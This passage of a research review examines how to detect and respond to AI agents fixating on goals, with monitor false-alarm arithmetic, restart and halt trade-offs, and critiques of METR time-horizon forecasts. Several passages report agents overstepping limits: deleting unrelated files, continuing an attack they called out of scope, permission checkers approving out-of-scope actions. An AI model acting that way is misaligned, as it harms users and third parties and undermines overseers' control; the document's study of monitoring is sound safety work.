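Repeated actions are the easiest to detect. According to *The cognitive companion* (2026), the agent framework OpenHands checks for five patterns of being stuck, while LangGraph by default just stops after 25 steps. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found the same call at least three times in a row in 12.4% of one model's runs and 28.9% of another's. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), a model tried to open a mechanical puzzle box, and success was lower where loops were more common, with a correlation of −0.69. A hard puzzle could cause both loops and failures, so the correlation doesn't show that loops caused the failures.

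It is sometimes sensible for an agent to repeat an action, such as rerunning a test after changing the code. *DeLoop* (2026) therefore counts a repeat only if the call and its result are both the same as before. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counts how often the agent has taken an action in the same observed state, and passes control to a second model for up to two actions when the count gets too high.

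Even these definitions would flag an agent that keeps checking whether a slow build has finished. They would also miss most of Claude Haiku 4.5's persistence on blocked repair tasks, because it kept varying its commands. Repetition also doesn't always mean an agent is fixated on its goal, since one agent in the evaluations study kept repeating that it was giving up.

Continuing to work after finding enough evidence is closer to the definition of over-persistence. Besides Chen and colleagues, whose monitor reminded agents of the errors they had already seen, several groups have measured this in search tasks. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) used human judgments of which documents were relevant and found that agents often retrieved useful evidence early, then kept searching with little result. In *SAAS* (2026), the share of searches that came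 after the agent had enough evidence rose to about 50% as training went on. *SAAS* argues that rewarding only the final answer gives an agent no information about whether another search is useful, which supports the idea that training can encourage over-persistence.

A monitor for real work usually can't tell useful persistence from fixation, because it doesn't know which evidence is sufficient. What counts as sufficient also depends on the use. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a search considered excessive in casual conversation may be justified in a medical diagnosis, and concludes that no universal threshold is practical.

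Widening scope is the signal most closely connected with harm, but it can occur without fixation. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested how often agents given ordinary tasks did more than the user had asked, such as deleting unrelated files. Claude Code never went beyond the request when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, but it did in 17.1% of the same scenarios when the prompt left this out. These agents were not necessarily stuck, so their behaviour may reflect unclear limits more than persistence.

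Existing checks miss many actions outside a task's scope. In *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), the permission checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code approved 54% to 93% of these actions and blocked some actions that were allowed. *ScopeJudge* (2026) tested language models as judges of security agents. The cheapest judge that still caught most violations had an F1 score of 0.66. F1 combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that are correct. Agreement between experts was 0.78. A fixed list of forbidden actions didn't work, because the same scan can be permitted on one machine and forbidden on another.

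An agent that expresses doubt but changes nothing is the closest signal to an evidence-action gap. Zhang and colleagues tested a program that looked for key phrases in an agent's reasoning and ended the search after the agent had called five results in a row useless. It raised average success by 6.4 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B and by 3.6 for Qwen3-8B. It did little for Qwen2.5-7B, which rarely wrote down such judgements, so the rule applied to only 5% of its questions with a permanently failing tool.

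This result is promising, but the program only had to recognise one kind of doubt in one kind of task. A debugging agent may write "this probably isn't the parser" and then sensibly run one last test of the parser. The agents in the Hugging Face attack often wrote that the attack was outside their task and carried on, but a keyword rule for failed searches would not have recognised those statements. None of these studies measured how often its signal would correctly identify goal fixation among the runs of a large deployment.

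### Why most flags for fixation could be wrong

The AUROC doesn't depend on how common failures are, but the share of flags that are right does. If a share $\pi$ of runs has the problem, and a monitor flags a share $d$ of those runs and a share $f$ of the others, then

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)f}$$

Suppose 300 of 1,000 runs will fail, and a monitor flags 80% of those but also wrongly flags 20% of the runs that would succeed. It flags 240 failing runs and 140 successful ones, so 63% of its flags are correct. The monitor in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* had similar results on Qwen3.6-27B, where 76% of its flags were correct with the strict threshold and 59% with the loose one.

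Now suppose that 100 of 100,000 runs are fixated, and that a much more accurate monitor detects 80% of them and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. It flags 80 fixated runs and 999 others, so only about 7% of its flags are right. For half of its flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.08%.

The false-alarm rate here is for a whole run. If a monitor checks each run 30 times, with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm each time, it will flag 26% of healthy runs. Real checks of the same run are not independent, so the figure would probably be lower, but a false-alarm rate measured on single steps can still be far below the rate for a whole run.

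Extra checks help if they are used to confirm a flag. Suppose a second monitor, equally accurate but with independent errors, reviews the 1,079 flagged runs. It would confirm the flags on 64 fixated runs and about 10 others, so 86% of the remaining flags would be right. But requiring both monitors to agree would miss 36 of the 100 fixated runs. Two language models reading the same transcript are also likely to share some errors.

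Nobody has published a rate of fixation in ordinary use. Anthropic's review of its security tests found very few incidents, but those incidents also required a configuration error, so milder fixation is probably more common. The rate also depends heavily on the task. At OpenAI, agents given tasks that no model had solved were far more likely to end up on the message board.

A developer can use this by monitoring runs more closely when their target is offline or their task may be impossible. If 5% of these runs were fixated, about 81% of the flags would be correct for the monitor that detects 80% of fixated runs and falsely flags 1% of the others. Focusing on these runs might improve results more than a better classifier would.

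### What should a flag trigger?

Even when a monitor correctly flags a problem, the response can do harm. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a monitor that predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted a failure, the harness either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to the agent's prompt. On HotpotQA, MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell from 64% to between 35% and 39%, depending on the version. GLM-4.7's fell by at most 4 points.

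Whether an intervention helps depends on how the agent reacts to it. Let $p$ be the share of runs that would fail without the monitor, $r$ the share of those that the intervention rescues, and $d$ the share of would-be successes that it ruins. The success rate rises only if

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

In a pilot on simulated household tasks, the monitor turned about 12% of Qwen-3-8B's failing runs into successes and about 56% of its successful runs into failures. At those rates, intervening could help only if more than 82% of runs would otherwise fail. The actual failure rate was 89%, and in the full test the best version raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a trial on about 50 tasks before deploying such a monitor.

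A restart is less disruptive if the new run can use what the old one achieved. When the monitor in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* stops a run, the harness starts a new one without the old conversation but offers the old code edits, which the agent can inspect, apply or ignore. Wang and colleagues chose this because written summaries of the failed attempt tended to lead the new agent into the same mistakes. With the loose threshold, restarting with the old edits available raised Qwen3.6-27B's success rate from 66.6% to 71.8%, while restarting from scratch raised it only to 66.8%.

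The reported figures imply that the monitor would stop about 388 of every 1,000 runs, of which 228 would have failed and 160 would have succeeded. Restarting with the old edits turns about 66 of the failures into successes but 14 of the successes into failures. For a restart from scratch, the numbers are 46 and 44. The monitor raises the same false alarms in both cases, but far fewer of them turn a success into a failure when the agent keeps its edits. Keeping the edits works better but uses 44% more tokens than running each task once, compared with 18% more for restarting from scratch.

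In web research, waiting for the agent to finish may be better still. Li and colleagues compared two methods. One made agents pause and reconsider when their confidence dropped, and the other restarted agents that finished with low confidence. For a similar number of steps, restarting was more accurate for both models on all three benchmarks. This fits their finding that confidence becomes informative only at the end. Waiting would be a poor policy for an agent that might harm someone before it finishes.

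A restart also doesn't help with an impossible task, because the new agent faces the same obstacle. Asking for help is more useful when the agent is blocked, and a reminder to consider asking can be harmless if it is specific. The monitor for blocked repair tasks sent no reminders on tasks without obstacles, while the general warnings that Vasudev and colleagues tested often interrupted agents that were about to succeed.

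Halting a run makes sense when fixation could be very costly. If a share $q$ of flags is right, a halt prevents harm $H$ in a fixated run and wastes work worth $L$ in a healthy one, halting is worthwhile when

$$qH > (1-q)L$$

If only 7% of flags are right, stopping the agent is justified when the harm prevented by a correct flag is at least about 12.5 times as large as the work lost to a wrong one. Preventing forty wasted steps in a sandbox would not meet that threshold, but preventing an attack on another company's servers easily could. The harness can also reduce $L$ by pausing the agent instead of ending its run, so a wrong flag loses only time.

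Somebody then has to review the paused runs, which would take 180 hours for the 1,079 flags in the example at ten minutes each. Reviewers could start with runs in which the agent is about to use a password, contact an outside system or change something it can't undo. They should probably judge that next action rather than diagnose the whole run, since both models and a human expert seldom found the decisive mistake when they read failed repairs. The harness can block actions that clearly exceed the agent's permissions before anyone decides whether the agent is fixated.

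## What does this imply for forecasts of autonomous capability?

An agent's choices about when to persist and when to quit, which a monitor tries to judge in a single run, also affect the benchmark scores that forecasters use to predict how much work agents will soon do alone. An agent that quits early scores lower than its skill allows. An agent that never quits may do well on a benchmark where every task has a solution, then waste days on real tasks that have none. Many forecasts extrapolate the time horizon of agents. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

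### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method for the suite of tasks that METR used until this autumn. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of a task. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

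$$\Pr(\text{success} \mid t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work unattended. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

Each run has a limit on tokens and time. Afterwards, METR checks whether the token budget was large enough and whether the agent cheated. METR does not describe a similar check for agents that stopped with most of their budget left. The curve uses only success or failure, so an agent that submits a wrong answer after ten minutes lowers the time horizon as much as one that could never have solved the task.

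### Why measurement is getting harder

A horizon is easy to estimate when an agent solves most short tasks and fails most long ones. The older suite has few long tasks, and good models now solve many of them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra also reports that, of the suite's 19 software tasks that would take a person more than 8 hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite.

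The human times are uncertain too. METR averages only the successful attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the estimated growth rate is more robust than the estimated horizons.

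Steady growth in time horizons may not mean steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated horizons for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. The systems found tasks that take humans 30 minutes barely harder than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

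In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an assessment METR published on November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that public models are quickly getting better at the skills that matter for AI research, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

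Longer tasks make it possible to measure progress in more capable models, but few people can spend weeks on a task just to establish how long it takes. Open-ended tasks need human graders, who are slower than a test suite and may disagree with each other.

### A constant risk of failure

In early 2025 a simple formula seemed to describe these results well. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time. If $\lambda$ is that failure rate, the chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

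$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

If an agent fails at a constant rate $\lambda$, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The 50% horizon is then $\ln 2/\lambda$, the 80% horizon is $\ln(0.8)/\ln(0.5) \approx 0.32$ times as long, and the 99% horizon is only about one seventieth of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25.

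A constant failure rate would arise if a task were a chain of subtasks and failing any one of them meant failing the whole task. Ord took the good fit of a constant rate as a hint that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

If an agent can drop a bad line of work, a wrong diagnosis wastes time without ruining the task. Its success rate can still fall exponentially with task length, though. Suppose an agent makes one serious mistake per hour of human time and recovers from half of them. It then makes 0.5 fatal mistakes per hour, which gives a 50% horizon of 1.4 hours. If it learns to recover from 90%, the rate falls to 0.1 and the horizon rises to 6.9 hours. The decline is exponential in both cases, and the 80% horizon is still 0.32 of the 50% horizon. A good exponential fit is therefore weak evidence that agents can't recover.

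The curve changes shape only if the chance of a fatal mistake depends on how far the agent has got. That chance might fall during a task as tests and working code make errors easier to find, or rise as failed attempts fill the context.

### Do agents fail less often later in a task?

Ord has since changed his mind. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes him as concluding that the failure rates of agents "systematically decline as the task goes on". Other analysts reached a similar view by fitting the curve $S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}}$, where $s$ sets the time scale and a $\kappa$ below 1 means the failure rate falls over time. One analysis that Zhao cites estimated $\kappa$ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people.

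These differences matter to a forecaster, as the following calculations from the formula show.

| Value of $\kappa$ | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | Success on tasks four times as long as the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant rate) | 0.32 | 6% |
| 0.9 | 0.28 | 9% |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 20% |
| 0.37 (people) | 0.05 | 31% |

An agent with a low $\kappa$ succeeds less often on short tasks, and more often on very long ones, than you would expect from its 50% horizon.

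An apparent fall in the failure rate doesn't show that agents get better at avoiding or repairing mistakes as they work, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose every task has a constant failure rate, with a half-life of 4 hours for half of the tasks and half an hour for the rest. The overall success rate is then 55% at one hour, 38% at two and 25% at four. The failure rate seems to fall sharply, but only because the hard tasks tend to fail early and leave mostly easier ones. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the original paper. Zhao proves that a curve like METR's can't rule it out when $\beta$ is 1 or less. Such a curve is compatible with failure rates that stay constant or even rise within every task.

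Repeated runs of the same task give more information about the failure rate. If the rate is constant, the chance that four runs of a task all succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task of the same kind that is four times as long. The horizon at which all four runs succeed half the time should therefore be four times shorter than the horizon at which a single run does. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data that found it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Under Zhao's model, this implies that the failure rate rises within a task, which is the opposite of Ord's revised view.

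The weak point of this inference is its assumption that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested the assumption with chains of simple arithmetic steps, where the first 24 steps of a 48-step problem were identical to a 24-step problem. Qwen3-8B got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole problem and in 573 of 800 when the problem continued. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, lost more accuracy than that on the first half of a 96-step problem. For Qwen3-8B, the longer lists of numbers in the prompt explained most of the loss.

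If real tasks work the same way, long ones are harder from the start, and an analyst could mistake this for agents getting worse as they work. These were small models doing arithmetic, so the size of the effect in METR's tasks is unknown. Final results alone can't show whether agents recover more or less often as a task proceeds.

Shen and colleagues measured recovery more directly by restarting failed bug repairs. In the SymPy run, most continuations succeeded even when they began just after a wrong diagnosis, which contradicts the strict version of the chain, where any wrong step is fatal.

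### What four tries are worth

Suppose a task has several possible lines and each has a 40% chance of succeeding. An agent that stays with its first line succeeds 40% of the time. An agent that can try four, and notices whenever one has failed, succeeds with probability

$$1 - 0.6^4 = 0.87$$

This requires the lines to be independent, but one model chooses all of them and may bring the same misunderstanding to each. METR's repeated runs give some idea of how strong the link could be. Zhao reports from another reanalysis that an agent's runs on one task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, never on another third, and sometimes on the rest. Lines within a run are not the same as separate runs, but a misunderstanding that makes six runs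 fail would probably make four lines fail too.

Suppose that every line works on a third of tasks, none works on another third, and each has a 20% chance on the rest. The average for a single line is still 40%, but four tries now raise success only to 53%, because they help with just the last third of tasks.

The agent also has to notice that a line of work has failed. In the command-line tests by Luo, Wei and colleagues described earlier, agents' own checks detected 61% of wrong solutions. An agent that submits the first solution to pass such a check will therefore often stop searching after a wrong early attempt. The table combines the two problems, assuming that the check never rejects a correct solution. The last column converts each gain into a longer time horizon using the constant-rate formula, which is only a rough guide when tasks differ this much.

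| Lines | Checks | Success with up to four lines | Horizon multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Perfect | 87% | 6.6 |
| Independent | Catch 61% of errors | 62% | 1.9 |
| Linked | Perfect | 53% | 1.4 |
| Linked | Catch 61% of errors | 46% | 1.2 |

Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for horizons. At that pace, the ability to drop bad lines of work would equal about eleven months of progress in the first row and less than one month in the last. A forecaster who expects more flexible agents to bring a jump in capability should therefore ask whether those agents also find different ideas and check them better.

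Dropping a line of work too early also shrinks the gain. If the agent in the second row wrongly rejects one correct solution in five, its success rate falls from 62% to 55%. Staying too long has a similar effect when the budget is fixed. An agent with perfect checks and independent lines succeeds 64% of the time instead of 87% if it has time for only two lines.

### Runs that end and runs that slow down

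Benchmarks of long engineering tasks often plot the average score against time. The curve usually flattens, which could mean that agents run out of ideas or that many of them have stopped. Zheng and colleagues separated the two. A run that has ended gains nothing more, so at any moment

$$\text{average gain rate} = \text{share of runs still working} \times \text{gain rate of those runs}$$

On AutoLab, the average gain rate fell from 79.7 points per budget early on (between 10% and 35% of the budget) to 9.1 in the last 40%. The share of runs still working fell from 81% to 44%, and the gain rate among those runs fell from about 98 points per budget to about 21. On a logarithmic scale, where these two factors add up, early endings account for 28% of the flattening and slower progress for the other 72%, so most of the flattening would remain if no agent ever quit.

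Quitting still affects comparisons between models. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stopped at a median of 21% of the declared budget. They ranked last per declared budget but first and second per hour worked, while DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from first to fifth. A forecaster who treats the per-budget ranking as a ranking of skill would therefore partly be measuring how long each model kept working.

Another benchmark, EdgeBench, doesn't let agents stop. Zheng and colleagues report that 31–43% of the gains its models made between hours 2 and 12 came after hour 6. Steady progress would have put 60% of the gains in those last six hours, so progress slowed on EdgeBench too, but it remained substantial. EdgeBench uses different tasks and models, so its results can't show how much the AutoLab agents would have gained from continuing.

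### Runs that never get to finish

On other benchmarks, agents are more likely to run out of time than to quit. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) gives agents 90 minutes for long command-line tasks and awards partial credit. Of 660 unresolved runs, 518 (79%) reached the limit while the agent was still working. These runs were far from complete, with average rewards from 0.10 to 0.35 across models, where 1 is a complete solution. At a constant pace, a run at 0.35 would need more than four hours in total, and a run at 0.10 would need fifteen.

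The paper argues that difficulty managing a long stretch of work limits agents more than errors in individual actions do. A low score could also just reflect a short budget. An agent that is still working at the deadline isn't necessarily doing useful work, because it could be stuck on a bad line of work.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, released in October 2026, found that many runs kept improving for a long time, including runs that never passed. But a large share of the total cost came from the last hour of runs that failed. The best of the 15 models, GPT-6 Astra, solved 37 of the 77 tasks.

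More time would help some of these runs but only make others more expensive. On AutoLab, where many agents left most of their budget unused, a larger budget would do little unless the harness also prevented agents from stopping or restarted them after they stopped. Anyone basing a forecast on either benchmark needs to know what limited the runs.

### Which scores are too low, and which too high?

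Several results suggest that benchmarks understate what agents can do. Zheng and colleagues found that agents often quit while similar runs were still gaining, and that a harness could recover some of the loss by restarting them. AISI's cyber tests showed that a small token budget can hide an ability completely. METR counts human times only from successful attempts, which also lowers its horizon estimates. Cotra notes that agents have built browsers and compilers, which would take a person weeks or months, and have done so better than a naive reading of their horizons would suggest.

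These examples mostly involve clear specifications and quick tests, which let an agent see when a line of work has failed. Real work often lacks both. METR acknowledges that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work and that performance drops substantially when people grade the result as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google have published on their own use of AI, and argues that the gap is enormous. At an 80% success rate, the horizons he derived for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He used a general capability index to derive them, so some of the gap may come from the extrapolation rather than from METR's measurements.

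Critics of Naam's comparison have also pointed to impossible tasks, which benchmark designers try to exclude but which still come up in workplaces. If 15% of internal tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Under the constant-rate model, that cuts its 80% horizon to about 27% of what it would be without impossible tasks. This would explain a factor of almost four and leave a factor of about nine unexplained. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, no agent, however skilled, would have an 80% horizon.

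Time horizons also don't measure how well an agent handles an impossible task. An agent that recognises an obstacle and asks for help counts as a failure, the same as one that spends its whole budget or breaks into another system. Models differed greatly on the blocked repair tasks, but a benchmark with only solvable tasks can't reveal those differences and may reward the more persistent agent.

These results suggest that scores are most likely to underestimate agents on well-specified work with quick tests, especially when the budget is small or the harness lets the agent stop whenever it tries to. They are most likely to overestimate agents on work where nobody knows whether the task is possible or the answer is correct. These errors don't cancel, because a single time horizon can be too short for the first kind of work and too long for the second.

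### What evaluators should record

Zheng and colleagues recommend that benchmarks report each agent's score together with the share of its budget it used and its progress per unit of working time. They also want evaluators to state whether the harness lets an agent end its run, to save every intermediate score, and to record why each run ended. These records take little effort to keep and would show whether an agent quit or ran out of time.

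An evaluator could measure how much early stopping lowers an agent's performance by running each task under three conditions with the same total budget. When the agent stops, the harness either ends the run, tells the agent to continue, or starts a new run and keeps the better result, which requires a grader to choose it. If telling the agent to continue improves the result, the agent could have made more progress on its current line of work. If only a new run helps, the agent was probably stuck on that line.

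If evaluators published every repeated run instead of an average, readers could see how often attempts fail together, and so how much a second line of work is likely to add. Graded checkpoints would help with the dispute over failure rates, particularly if evaluators gave agents the same opening steps in a short task and a long one, as Zhao did.

Evaluators should also include some impossible tasks and count a correct stop or a useful request for help as a success. They would need to report this score separately from the time horizon, since an agent that gives up on everything would do well on the impossible tasks and fail the rest.
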